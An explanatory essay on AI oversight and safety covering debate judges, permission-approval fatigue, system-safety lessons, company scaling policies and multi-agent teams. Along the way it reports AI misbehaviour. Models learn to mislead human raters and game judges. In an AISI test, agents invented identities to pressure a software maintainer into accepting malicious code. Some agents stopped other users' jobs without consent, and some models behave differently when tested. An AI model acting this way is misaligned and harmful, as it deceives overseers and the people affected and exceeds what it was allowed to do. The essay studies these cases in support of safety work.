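Participants who explained their verdict by referring to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who gave explanations. This suggests that telling judges to focus on physical evidence might help them. Perhaps better judges pay attention to it anyway and the instruction would achieve little, but that would be easy to test.

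### Is there a threshold?

If a threshold exists, it doesn't seem to depend on how much the judge knows beforehand. When Carro and colleagues repeated their experiment with AI judges, the small open model Gemma-3-4B answered 72.3% of the questions correctly before reading the debates and 47.5% afterwards. The human judges had started with much lower accuracy and improved. Being able to follow an argument may matter more than already knowing the answer, but this is only a guess, because people and small models differ in many other ways.

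Of the stronger AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop might have been due to chance. These results are hard to explain with a single threshold for every judge and question.

Developers may also be able to make up for a weaker judge by changing the format of the debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training in which one model answers, a second criticises the answer, and an AI judge decides. When the first model was given an extra turn to reply, a weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the normal judge was without that turn. These were AI judges, so the extra turn might not help human judges, who get tired of reading.

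### Training against the judge

In the experiments with people, the debaters did not learn from the verdicts. A model in training would be adjusted using many thousands of judgments, and could find weaknesses that no experimenter had thought of. In the debate-training study, a model with no critic learned to put remarks like "The judge is convinced" in its answers.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported a similar effect on people. They trained small models on rewards meant to imitate human approval, then asked people to check the models' work. The raters had three minutes for a question about a long passage and ten minutes for a program. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but raters approved wrong answers much more often. The rate rose from 41% to 65% in one question-answering test and by 18 percentage points for programs.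 Some of the faulty programs passed every simple test the raters wrote.

The 2024 paper *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* was for a while the best-known evidence that ordinary training teaches models to fool their raters. Then Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They describe their results as partial, and their summary doesn't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. In experiments with Williams, Carroll had already found models manipulating simulated users. The incentive is real, but the 2024 figures are poor evidence of how strongly it affects human raters.

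The kind of mistakes a judge makes matters as well as the number. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined AI judges in 20 combinations of model, task and format. In 14 of them, at least 70% of the mistakes were wrong answers accepted rather than right answers rejected. If human raters err the same way, a model can gain more by making its mistakes look convincing than by making its correct answers clearer.

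### Approving an agent's actions

Unlike raters and debate judges, who know that their job is to judge, someone using a coding agent is trying to get other work done, and the agent keeps interrupting to ask permission. These conditions encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations without checking them enough.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. An approval rate alone can't show that users are careless.

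Anthropic tested whether people were checking permission requests by having a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. When the others approved it, nothing dangerous ran.

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Fatigue or habit probably explains this decline, but it can't explain most of the failures, since more than four in five testers approved the command even near the start. Some may not have read it, while others may have read it and trusted the agent, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. Fewer requests would help people who are too busy to read, but wouldn't do much for people who defer to the agent.

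Real users might be more careful than the testers, who worked in a special environment instead of on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly, because it published the results while announcing a feature that replaces most of these requests with an automated check. But the failure rate was so high that these doubts don't change much. If real users caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers, they would still miss almost 60%.

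Expecting people to read every request is also unreasonable. Anthropic says developers may face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. At 30 seconds each, 200 requests would take an hour and 40 minutes. Many users avoid this by turning the safeguard off. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands.

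Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests. They may reject a plan just because they dislike it, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch dangers, but it does suggest that they read plans. A plan also gives them context that a single command lacks.

Experienced users seem to supervise agents differently from new ones. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. After around 750 sessions, the figure exceeds 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That could be a sensible use of limited attention when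 mistakes are reversible, but it doesn't protect against a single command that does permanent damage before the user notices.

### A maintainer who refused

In July 2026 a person stopped an attack in much less favourable circumstances than in the Claude Code study. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine test of how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. The institute ran the challenge 122 times, using several models. In ten runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

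In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, into approving the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real-world harm.

The test conditions were unusual. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse and given the agents open access to the internet. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear impossible to solve within its intended limits, though agents also misbehaved in some runs that were set up correctly. AISI can't yet say how far the agents treated the test as fictional. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so they shouldn't be counted as 19 separate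 failures.

The incident supports the view that safety is mainly a matter of people, because the agent tried to reach its goal by influencing a person's judgment, and securing the software against technical attack wouldn't have prevented that. It equally supports trust in human review, since the person made the right decision under deliberate pressure. But AISI was uneasy about how close some of the attempts came, and said that the margin rested "on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". Technical measures also helped, as automated security monitoring detected unusual network traffic and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

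Their different situations plausibly explain why this maintainer refused when most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. A maintainer expects strangers to submit bad code, and rejecting it is part of the job. The testers were working with an assistant that had been helpful until then, on a task they wanted to finish. But we can't tell from a single refusal how often maintainers would refuse. A project that depends on one person also has no protection when that person is tired or persuaded.

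### When reviewers fail together

The obvious answer is to add more reviewers. Suppose that three people check each change and each misses 10% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same fault only

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.1\%$$

of the time. But reviewers often read the same description of a change, written by the agent that made it. Suppose that this message persuades all three to approve a faulty change 5% of the time, and that otherwise they make independent mistakes as before. They now all miss

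$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.001 \approx 5.1\%$$

of faults, about 50 times as many. Adding seven more reviewers who read the same message would leave the figure at about 5%.

A company that checks its reviewers one at a time can easily overlook this problem, because each person would now miss 14.5% of faults, only a little worse than 10%. Someone who assumed the reviewers' errors were independent would multiply the three rates and expect all three to miss the same fault about 0.3% of the time, when the true figure is 17 times higher. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a similar concern about using AI agents for safety research. Human judgment is systematically flawed on tasks with no clear standard of success, so several studies can share an error that nobody detects. The paper explains that misjudging how pieces of evidence are correlated can spoil a safety assessment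 even when each piece is correct.

Condorcet's jury theorem, which Irving and Askell cite in favour of using groups of judges, rests on the same assumption. If each of 101 judges is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Majority voting therefore magnifies the judges' tendency to be right or wrong, so a message that pushes every judge slightly below 50% does much more damage to a large jury than to one judge.

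Carro and colleagues found some support for having judges decide separately. When they combined people's individual verdicts in a vote weighted by confidence, the groups were right 65.3% of the time after a debate, up from 45.8%. Letting people talk after reading the debate added nothing. Among AI judges, panels of seven copies of one model also gained nothing from discussion, while panels of different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. Copies of a model are likely to find the same arguments convincing, so their verdicts are far from independent.

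For the three code reviewers, it would help to keep one of them from seeing the agent's message at all. That person would examine only the code and still miss 10% of faults. All three would then miss

$$0.05 \times 0.1 + 0.95 \times 0.001 \approx 0.6\%,$$

roughly a ninth of the previous rate, with no extra staff. The agent could still hide something misleading in the code itself, such as a false comment, and the third reviewer would need more time without the explanation.

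## How organisations and groups change what a safeguard does

Only the company can arrange for one of the three code reviewers to work without seeing the agent's message. The company also decides who can stop a release and what happens after a worrying test result, so the same safeguard can work well in one organisation and achieve almost nothing in another. System safety, a field that grew out of studying accidents in areas such as aviation and nuclear power, is largely about decisions like these.

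### Safe parts in an unsafe system

According to the system-safety argument, an accident can happen even when every part does what its designers specified. Dobbe, who applies Nancy Leveson's lessons to AI, describes a fatal 2016 crash in Florida in which a Tesla on Autopilot did not brake for a lorry crossing the highway. Federal investigators found that Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a lorry in that position, so missing it was not a malfunction. The driver was supposed to watch the road, but the investigators found that the car's design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods.

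That crash also involved human mistakes, so an invented example shows the logic more clearly. Suppose an agent flags every risky change to a company's software, and reviewers answer every flag within 24 hours. The publishing system releases any change after 12 hours if nobody has objected. Each part passes its own test, but a risky change can go out up to 12 hours before anyone looks at it.

Let $A$, $R$ and $P$ be the claims that the agent, the reviewers and the publishing system meet their specifications, and let $S$ be the claim that no risky change goes out unreviewed. Then

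$$A \wedge R \wedge P \;\not\Rightarrow\; S.$$

To get to $S$, we also need the claim that the publishing delay is at least as long as the review time, which is about how the parts fit together. This is why Leveson calls safety an emergent property. Kroll and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI, arguing that scores for alignment, fairness or robustness describe a component and don't establish safety on their own.

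Work on components is still worthwhile. If the agent flagged only half of the risky changes, a longer delay wouldn't help with the ones it missed. Kroll and colleagues agree that component checks are necessary. Their view is compatible with Leveson's first lesson, that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". A system can be safe with an unreliable part if something else catches that part's failures, and some organisations manage this. To arrange it, engineers have to know how and how often the part fails, so they still need to test it.

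A better objection is that "emergent" can excuse vagueness. If someone claims that safety emerges from the whole system but can't say which parts interact or how, nobody can check the claim or act on it. Kroll and colleagues use a fairly modest definition, in which a property is emergent if it is much simpler to describe for the whole system than for its parts. Engineers can still explain such a property through the parts and their connections, as in the example, where they only have to compare 12 hours with 24.

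*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gives a measured example. Nine AI agents chose between two services, A, which could complete six jobs, and B, which could complete two. Suppose that each agent picks A with probability 7/9. If all nine base their choice on the same random number, they all go to the same service, and the group completes on average

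$$\tfrac{7}{9} \times 6 + \tfrac{2}{9} \times 2 \approx 5.1 \text{ jobs.}$$

The agents complete about 7.4 of the eight on average if they choose independently, and all eight if exactly seven go to A and two to B. Someone who watched only one agent would see it choose A equally often in both cases.

The researchers gave the agents either one shared number or a different number each. With two of the models, Sol and Gemini, the agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both cases, but the groups' results differed markedly. This shows that an emergent property can be described exactly, and that a test of individual agents would have missed this one.

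### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed. At the televised hearings, the physicist Richard Feynman demonstrated how the rubber failed in the cold. Kroll and colleagues point out that this failure explains the explosion but not the decision to launch, because people at NASA and its contractors already knew about the risk.

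Gas had damaged O-rings on several space shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster. The design did not allow for any damage, but each time the shuttle came home safely, and engineers and managers gradually came to accept some damage. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who investigated the decision to launch Challenger, called this the normalisation of deviance. People tolerate a departure from the rules, nothing terrible happens, and the departure becomes the new rule. They then compare the next departure with the new rule instead of the original one, so it looks small.

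The earlier flights were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Challenger's last flight was the programme's 25th. If every flight had carried a 5% risk of disaster, the first 24 would all have succeeded with probability $0.95^{24} \approx 29\%$. Those flights had also launched in warmer weather, so they were even weaker evidence about a launch in the cold. Testing a model on one distribution of requests and releasing it into another creates the same problem.

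The evening before the Challenger launch, with freezing temperatures forecast, engineers at the company that made the boosters recommended waiting. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and the company's managers then overruled their own engineers. The engineers in effect had to prove that the launch was dangerous, when the managers should have had to show that it was safe. Kroll and colleagues conclude that an organisation must give people who dissent a real ability to affect the decision, as well as permission to disagree.

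Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem's good performance in a military tanker was enough evidence for the 737 MAX. The subsystem worked differently in the passenger jet, and Boeing didn't tell pilots about important differences. After fatal crashes, regulators grounded the whole fleet for well over a year. Kroll and colleagues blame business pressure, which led Boeing to suppress many of the safety activities that might have caught the problem.

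It's reasonable to doubt how far lessons from aviation carry over to AI. An O-ring can't try to evade inspection, but a model may behave differently when it detects a test, and in the AISI incident an agent invented people to put pressure on a reviewer. If an agent can search for gaps in the system around it, its goals matter a great deal, which is a reason to do more work on the model itself. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that AI is too novel for the old lessons. I think they are mostly right about the organisations, since the people who decide whether to release a model face schedules and rivals much as NASA's managers did, but the analogy is considerably weaker for the model itself.

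### Promises made in advance

One remedy is to decide what a warning will trigger before anyone is under pressure to ignore it. Kroll and colleagues describe how large technology companies do this to keep their services running. A company might promise that a service will work 99.9% of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. If the service uses up this "error budget", the team delays new features until it is reliable again. Executives can usually overrule the delay, but the company makes this deliberately difficult and expects a written review afterwards. The arrangement works partly because reliability is also good for business, and it is less clear that pausing AI development would be.

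Anthropic made a promise of this kind in September 2023, when it committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), if a model became too capable for its existing safeguards, the company would first try interim measures, such as blocking some replies. If those weren't adequate, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It would also pause training of comparable or stronger models until its security was ready. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a danger threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

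In February 2026 Anthropic removed the unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that the company cannot commit to following the industry recommendations alone. Anthropic still promises to delay development if necessary when it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close to having one. It makes the same promise for when every rival with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk.

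The same test result can therefore lead to a different action. Under the old policy, a model that became too capable for its safeguards triggered restrictions. Now Anthropic has to publish a report every three to six months on the risks and why it thinks the benefits justify them. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that rivals pose anyway, its board and a separate trust must approve the report. Some reports also require outside review. These requirements constrain the company but still allow it to go ahead.

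Anthropic's main reason is that a pause by one careful developer could leave the least careful developers to set the pace. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) added that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Governments had also acted slowly, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the security measures that stronger models would need. Anthropic could have defined the future requirements to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose. Semafor quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

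The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. This criticism can be right even if the new policy is better, because when a company drops a promise that has become hard to keep, outsiders have little reason to trust its next one. However, the 2025 policy was already conditional, since Anthropic said in a footnote that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

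Whether a lone pause would help depends on how rivals respond. Suppose that Anthropic contributes a small risk $a$ of catastrophe and everyone else contributes $b$, and that a pause removes $a$ but raises the others' risk by a fraction $\delta$. The total changes from $a + b$ to $b(1 + \delta)$, so the pause makes things worse only if

$$\delta > \frac{a}{b}.$$

If Anthropic accounts for a tenth of the total risk, a rise of more than about 11% in other developers' risk would cancel the benefit of Anthropic stopping. If it accounts for half, their risk would have to double. Anthropic's argument for continuing is plausible for a small, careful developer, but gets weaker as the developer's share of the risk grows. Nobody has a good estimate of $\delta$, the rise in the others' risk, and a company that wants to continue has an interest in assuming it is large.

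This is not clearly a case of the normalisation of deviance, because Anthropic announced its change and gave its reasons, whereas NASA's standards slipped gradually through a series of decisions that each seemed minor. Later revisions also went in more than one direction. In April 2026 the company added that it might pause in other situations, and gave its trust the power to request outside reviews. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases, which is weaker than a promise to do so.

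The new arrangement could still lead to normalisation. Anthropic's reports are supposed to describe any gap between its safeguards and its recommendations for the industry. If the same gap appears in report after report and nothing bad happens, readers and staff may stop treating it as a problem.

Changes to thresholds also need watching. Anthropic revised its threshold for AI that automates research in April and again in July. It published both revisions and explained that the threshold was hard to define, which may well be true. Kroll and colleagues describe how Silicon Valley Bank's own stress test showed that it was vulnerable to rising interest rates, and its risk department then changed the model's assumptions. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later. A company that changes a threshold as its models get more capable should be able to show that it isn't doing what the bank's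 risk department did.

Other companies also say that their safeguards may depend on what competitors do. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, its main policy on severe risks, to say that it "may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Google also says that its adoption of its safety protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

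Each clause is reasonable on its own, since a safeguard that only one company uses may achieve little. Together they could let one company's decision lower everyone's standards. If one developer drops its safeguards, a second may lower its own to slightly above that level, and a third can then cite both to justify lowering its own. The conditions in OpenAI's clause would slow this down, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

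Incidents can also push companies to tighten their rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed several safety practices in August 2026 and began rewriting the Preparedness Framework. One of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had concluded that another might have reached its critical threshold for cyberattacks. Customers can also apply pressure, as users did when they protested over GPT-4o. Competition is the only one of these influences that the companies have written into their policies.

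### When a team of agents shares responsibility

Groups of AI agents can have organisational problems of their own, even when every agent runs on the same well-trained model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine (a project manager and eight programmers) on the same task. The comparison covered five Anthropic models, usually with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement.

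In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. They could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

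Teams of agents usually put saving money ahead of patients more than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. Researchers could not have predicted either pattern from testing a single agent or from the team's result on the other task.

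Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders often fail to help in an emergency. Each programmer looked after its own module. Teams ran the whole program on real data less often than single agents did, found harm less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they found. Users often want an agent to stay within its assigned task, but here that left no agent responsible for the patients' safety.

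To test the explanation, the researchers estimated how much each arrangement improved on the ordinary team, then how much of that improvement remained after accounting for whether agents had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | More sepsis cases caught than by the ordinary team (points) | Left after accounting for testing, finding and fixing (points) |
|---|---|---|
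| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was one of the programmers, who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. The lead's advantage mostly disappears in the last column, so the lead probably helped by getting the team to test and fix things. The document, in which the manager set out safety requirements before dividing up the work, seems instead to have made each programmer more cautious. The lead and the document together were the most reliable remedy. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to focus on safety. The group chat's gain might have been due to chance.

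This is decent evidence for diffusion of responsibility, but not conclusive. Runs in which agents tested the program may have differed in other ways. The model that labelled the agents' behaviour also had access to the number of cases each run had missed, which could have biased its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. In the news task, the same behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one of the five models.

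The researchers also tried a version of the lead in teams writing consulting proposals, some of them for ethically dubious clients. This "ethics lead" sat outside the normal chain of command and had explicit authority over the team, a kind of authority that Challenger's engineers had lacked. With Opus 4.1, the model with the clearest gap, the team's proposals scored higher on ethics than a single agent's. But another model did the scoring, and all the agents were versions of Claude, so it's uncertain how well an ethics lead would work elsewhere.

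### One agent for each user or one for everyone

The agents in those teams at least shared a goal. In everyday use, people will often have their own agents, which then compete for the same calendar or budget. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that served everyone with teams in which each user had a separate agent. It tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba on 77 scenarios in four settings.

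The coordinator got better group results than the team in every setting, though the size of the gap varied a lot. In one setting, researchers' agents shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value and the team achieved 30%. The team achieved 7% when its agents couldn't communicate. In another setting, agents had to get software changes approved before a deadline, and the Opus 5 coordinator reached 92% and the team 81%.

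Larger teams often did less. As the number of agents sharing the computing budget rose from four to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. Agents running on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so the group's total score can hide unfair treatment of individual users.

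Communication did not always help either. In a clinic where agents had to book urgent patients into a full calendar, Opus 5 agents succeeded 81% of the time when they could not message each other and 69.5% when they could. Agents without messaging could still share information through patients' notes, so perhaps the extra messages mostly got in the way.

The remedies that worked were specific to each problem. For the computing budget, the researchers added a lead agent with no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs by value. Teams of four and eight then did better than the coordinator, though the largest teams did not. In the clinic, the agents often recognised a patient as urgent but offered a later appointment or another alternative. Stricter instructions about booking raised the Opus 5 team's success from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

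A lead barely helped when agents placed group orders or booked trips. One user would make a request, such as ordering only a side dish. Other agents nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but that agent had often finished before the message arrived. When the researchers reran failed cases with Opus 5, 45.5% succeeded unchanged and 47.4% succeeded when only a lead could place the order. With a simple technical check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73.1% succeeded.

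The best safeguard for a group of agents depends on why the group fails. It may be a person or agent with authority, a clearer instruction or a piece of software. Someone also has to be in a position to introduce it. Paliskara and colleagues point out that many shared workspaces arise without anyone designing them, so they may have nobody to appoint a lead or install a check.

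## The dispute over whether safety is a technical or a social problem

Some teams of agents did better when one agent had authority over the rest. Others did better when software blocked an order until the agent placing it had read its messages. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether social or technical remedies matter more in general. Some think that social conditions determine whether any technical advance makes people safer. Others think that giving AI systems the right goals is a separate technical problem that good institutions alone would not solve.

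### The case that social conditions decide

Critch (2024) argues in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* that no technical advance in AI is safe in itself, because its effect depends on who receives it and what they do with it. His examples concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. An obedient model will help a user write code for an unsafe AGI, and a truthful model will correctly answer that user's questions. Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, helps developers understand what they are building and therefore build it faster, which may intensify a race between companies.

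Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument about a model's outputs, but Critch extends it to research. He also rejects the idea that safety and capabilities work are opposites. A model that does what people want is easier to sell and more useful to its developers, so progress on alignment almost always speeds up AI development. Critch wants researchers to think through how companies, governments and users will apply their ideas, rather than avoid such work or look for a field that is certain to help.

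Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, go further and call the prevailing technical agenda inadequate. At the time, large companies were reportedly investing in AI safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. Lazar and Nelson claim that "only a sociotechnical approach" can limit the dangers, though Lazar's account of this approach still includes a lot of technical work. At a Stanford meeting that Valenzuela and Harding (2024) describe in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, he said the best hope was to combine deep technical work with an equally robust understanding of incentives and power.

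Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger use the strongest wording in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety* (2023), calling safety "a human and social concern, not a technical one". They point out that engineers designed seatbelts and crash-test dummies for the average male body, and that women then died in car crashes at much higher rates. During the COVID-19 pandemic, pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, often missed dangerously low levels in darker-skinned patients.

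These are good examples of narrow expertise doing harm, but the remedies include technical fixes such as a better dummy and a better-calibrated sensor. The engineers didn't know whom to design for and test on. The examples are therefore stronger evidence for putting other experts on technical teams, which Vallor and Luger also recommend, than for the claim that safety isn't a technical concern.

Dobbe, who treats safety as an emergent property, told AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, that a "safe frontier model" is an oxymoron and that frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) are unsafe by design. The first claim follows from his view of safety. The second needs a separate argument about the model, because if safety belongs only to whole systems, a model by itself is neither safe nor unsafe.

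### Why companies may stop short

Krueger (2023), in the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, gives an economic reason why alignment alone won't make AI safe. Safety is expensive, and keeping people involved will cost more and more, because an organisation may need weeks to discuss its results and decide what to do, while an AI system could take the next step in milliseconds. Safety from extinction is also a common good, so a company has too little reason to pay for it when everyone benefits whether or not they paid.

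Krueger imagines a developer who could make a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, that risk amounts to an average of 8,000 deaths, or one for every $125,000 earned. The developer gets all the money but bears only a tiny part of the risk.

He also describes a "ditch of danger". Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it doesn't do anything useful. But as alignment improves, the system becomes useful enough to sell before it becomes trustworthy.

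Suppose that a system would earn its maker $1 billion and that a failure would cost the world $1 trillion, but that the company could lose at most $20 billion before it went bankrupt. If $p$ is the probability of failure, the company expects to profit whenever

$$20p < 1, \quad \text{or } p < 5\%.$$

If the company's earnings are the only benefit, the world as a whole gains only when

$$1{,}000p < 1, \quad \text{or } p < 0.1\%.$$

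Alignment research that reduces $p$ from 6% to 4% would then make things worse. The company would keep the system off the market at 6% but release it at 4%, which gives the world an expected loss of $40 billion. Research that reduced $p$ to 0.05% would solve the problem, and so would a regulator who blocked the release at 4%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that partial technical progress can increase risk when the company making the decision doesn't bear most of the loss.

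Even complete success at alignment doesn't settle whose wishes the system follows. Krueger asks what would happen if everybody woke up a thousand times smarter, a situation that resembles having AI that serves each user. Many people would probably start exploiting flaws in laws and customs that nobody exploits today. AI that serves its developer is more like only the head of one AI company waking up smarter, which would give that person enormous power.

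### The case for a separate technical problem

Paul Christiano, who worked on the debate experiments at OpenAI, excludes these questions from his definition of alignment. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) defines an AI as aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He called this property "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP.

The definition concerns what the system is trying to do, not whether it succeeds. If an assistant buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges, Christiano still calls the assistant aligned. Better information would improve the assistant without making it more aligned. Christiano prefers the narrow definition because he thinks the problems it leaves out are much less urgent and probably need different techniques.

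A reader who replied to Critch's post used a definition of this kind to challenge its framing. If an AI does what its user wants and the result is a disaster, the reader would say that "we successfully aligned AI and things went wrong anyway". On this view, alignment is still a meaningful goal, and making AI obedient may be worthwhile on average, though it can also do harm.

Research that reduces the risk from AI that disobeys people may increase the risk from people who misuse obedient AI. Whether such research is worthwhile depends on the sizes of the two risks. Suppose the risk of disaster is 10% from disobedience and 4% from misuse, for a total of about 14%. Research that halves the risk from disobedience but increases the risk from misuse by a quarter reduces the total to 10%. If the risks are instead 4% from disobedience and 10% from misuse, the same research raises the total to 14.5%.

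So the reader is right that obedience research can be a good bet without being safe in every case. But estimating these risks requires some idea of who will control AI and what they will do with it, which is the kind of social model Critch asks for. Another reader objected that nobody has good social models of any technology, even in retrospect. That makes the estimates rough, but a researcher who claims obedience helps on average is still relying on a social model.

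A more serious difficulty for Christiano's separation is that models change what people want. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, calls this "performative target shift". If a model persuades its operator to want what it was already going to do, it ends up doing what the operator wants. Christiano could reply that only the operator's wishes before the persuasion count. But people also change their minds for good reasons, so someone would have to distinguish fair influence from manipulation before judging whether the model was aligned. Christiano calls "what H wants" a problematic phrase and says clarifying it is part of the problem.

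The separation is also hard to maintain in practice. In 2022 Christiano worried that if companies presented very cautious, inoffensive chatbots as successes of alignment, frustrated users would turn against alignment. That backlash would be a social effect on a technical project. Casper, in *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications*, agreed about the danger but disputed the separation.

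### Can institutions control a capable system with the wrong goals?

Laws and company rules usually work because someone can detect a violation and stop or punish whoever is responsible. An AI system far more capable than its overseers might hide what it was doing, persuade them to leave it alone, or act faster than they could respond. If it also had the wrong goals, even good institutions might be unable to contain it. This is the main reason to think the technical problem needs its own solution.

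*What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, describes three possible outcomes. People can avoid the problem by never building superintelligent agents, meaning agents much more capable than any human. If they do build them, they will either handle the problem or fail. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for many years, said in a 2026 statement quoted by Großmann that the only reasonable response to the risk of extinction is to stop AI development until someone solves alignment.

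Stopping AI development would require laws, international agreements and inspections, so people who take the technical problem most seriously can end up asking for the most demanding social measures. Krueger, who approaches safety from the social side, similarly says that people may have to forgo AI "to a significant extent for a long time". The claim that institutions can't rescue anyone is most plausible after someone has built a superintelligent system with the wrong goals, because before then institutions can still affect whether anyone builds one.

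In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Rick Korzekwa (2023) makes a related argument about timing. Regulators usually let a company develop a product, test it, and sell it if it passes. One of Korzekwa's two reasons why this isn't enough for advanced AI is that tests don't reliably show how a system will behave later. In one experiment, human judges were supposed to reward a simulated robot for grasping an object. The robot instead learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, which only looked like grasping. In a simulation of evolution, a researcher tried to remove organisms that reproduced too fast by measuring each one in a separate test environment. The organisms evolved to recognise that environment and stop reproducing there.

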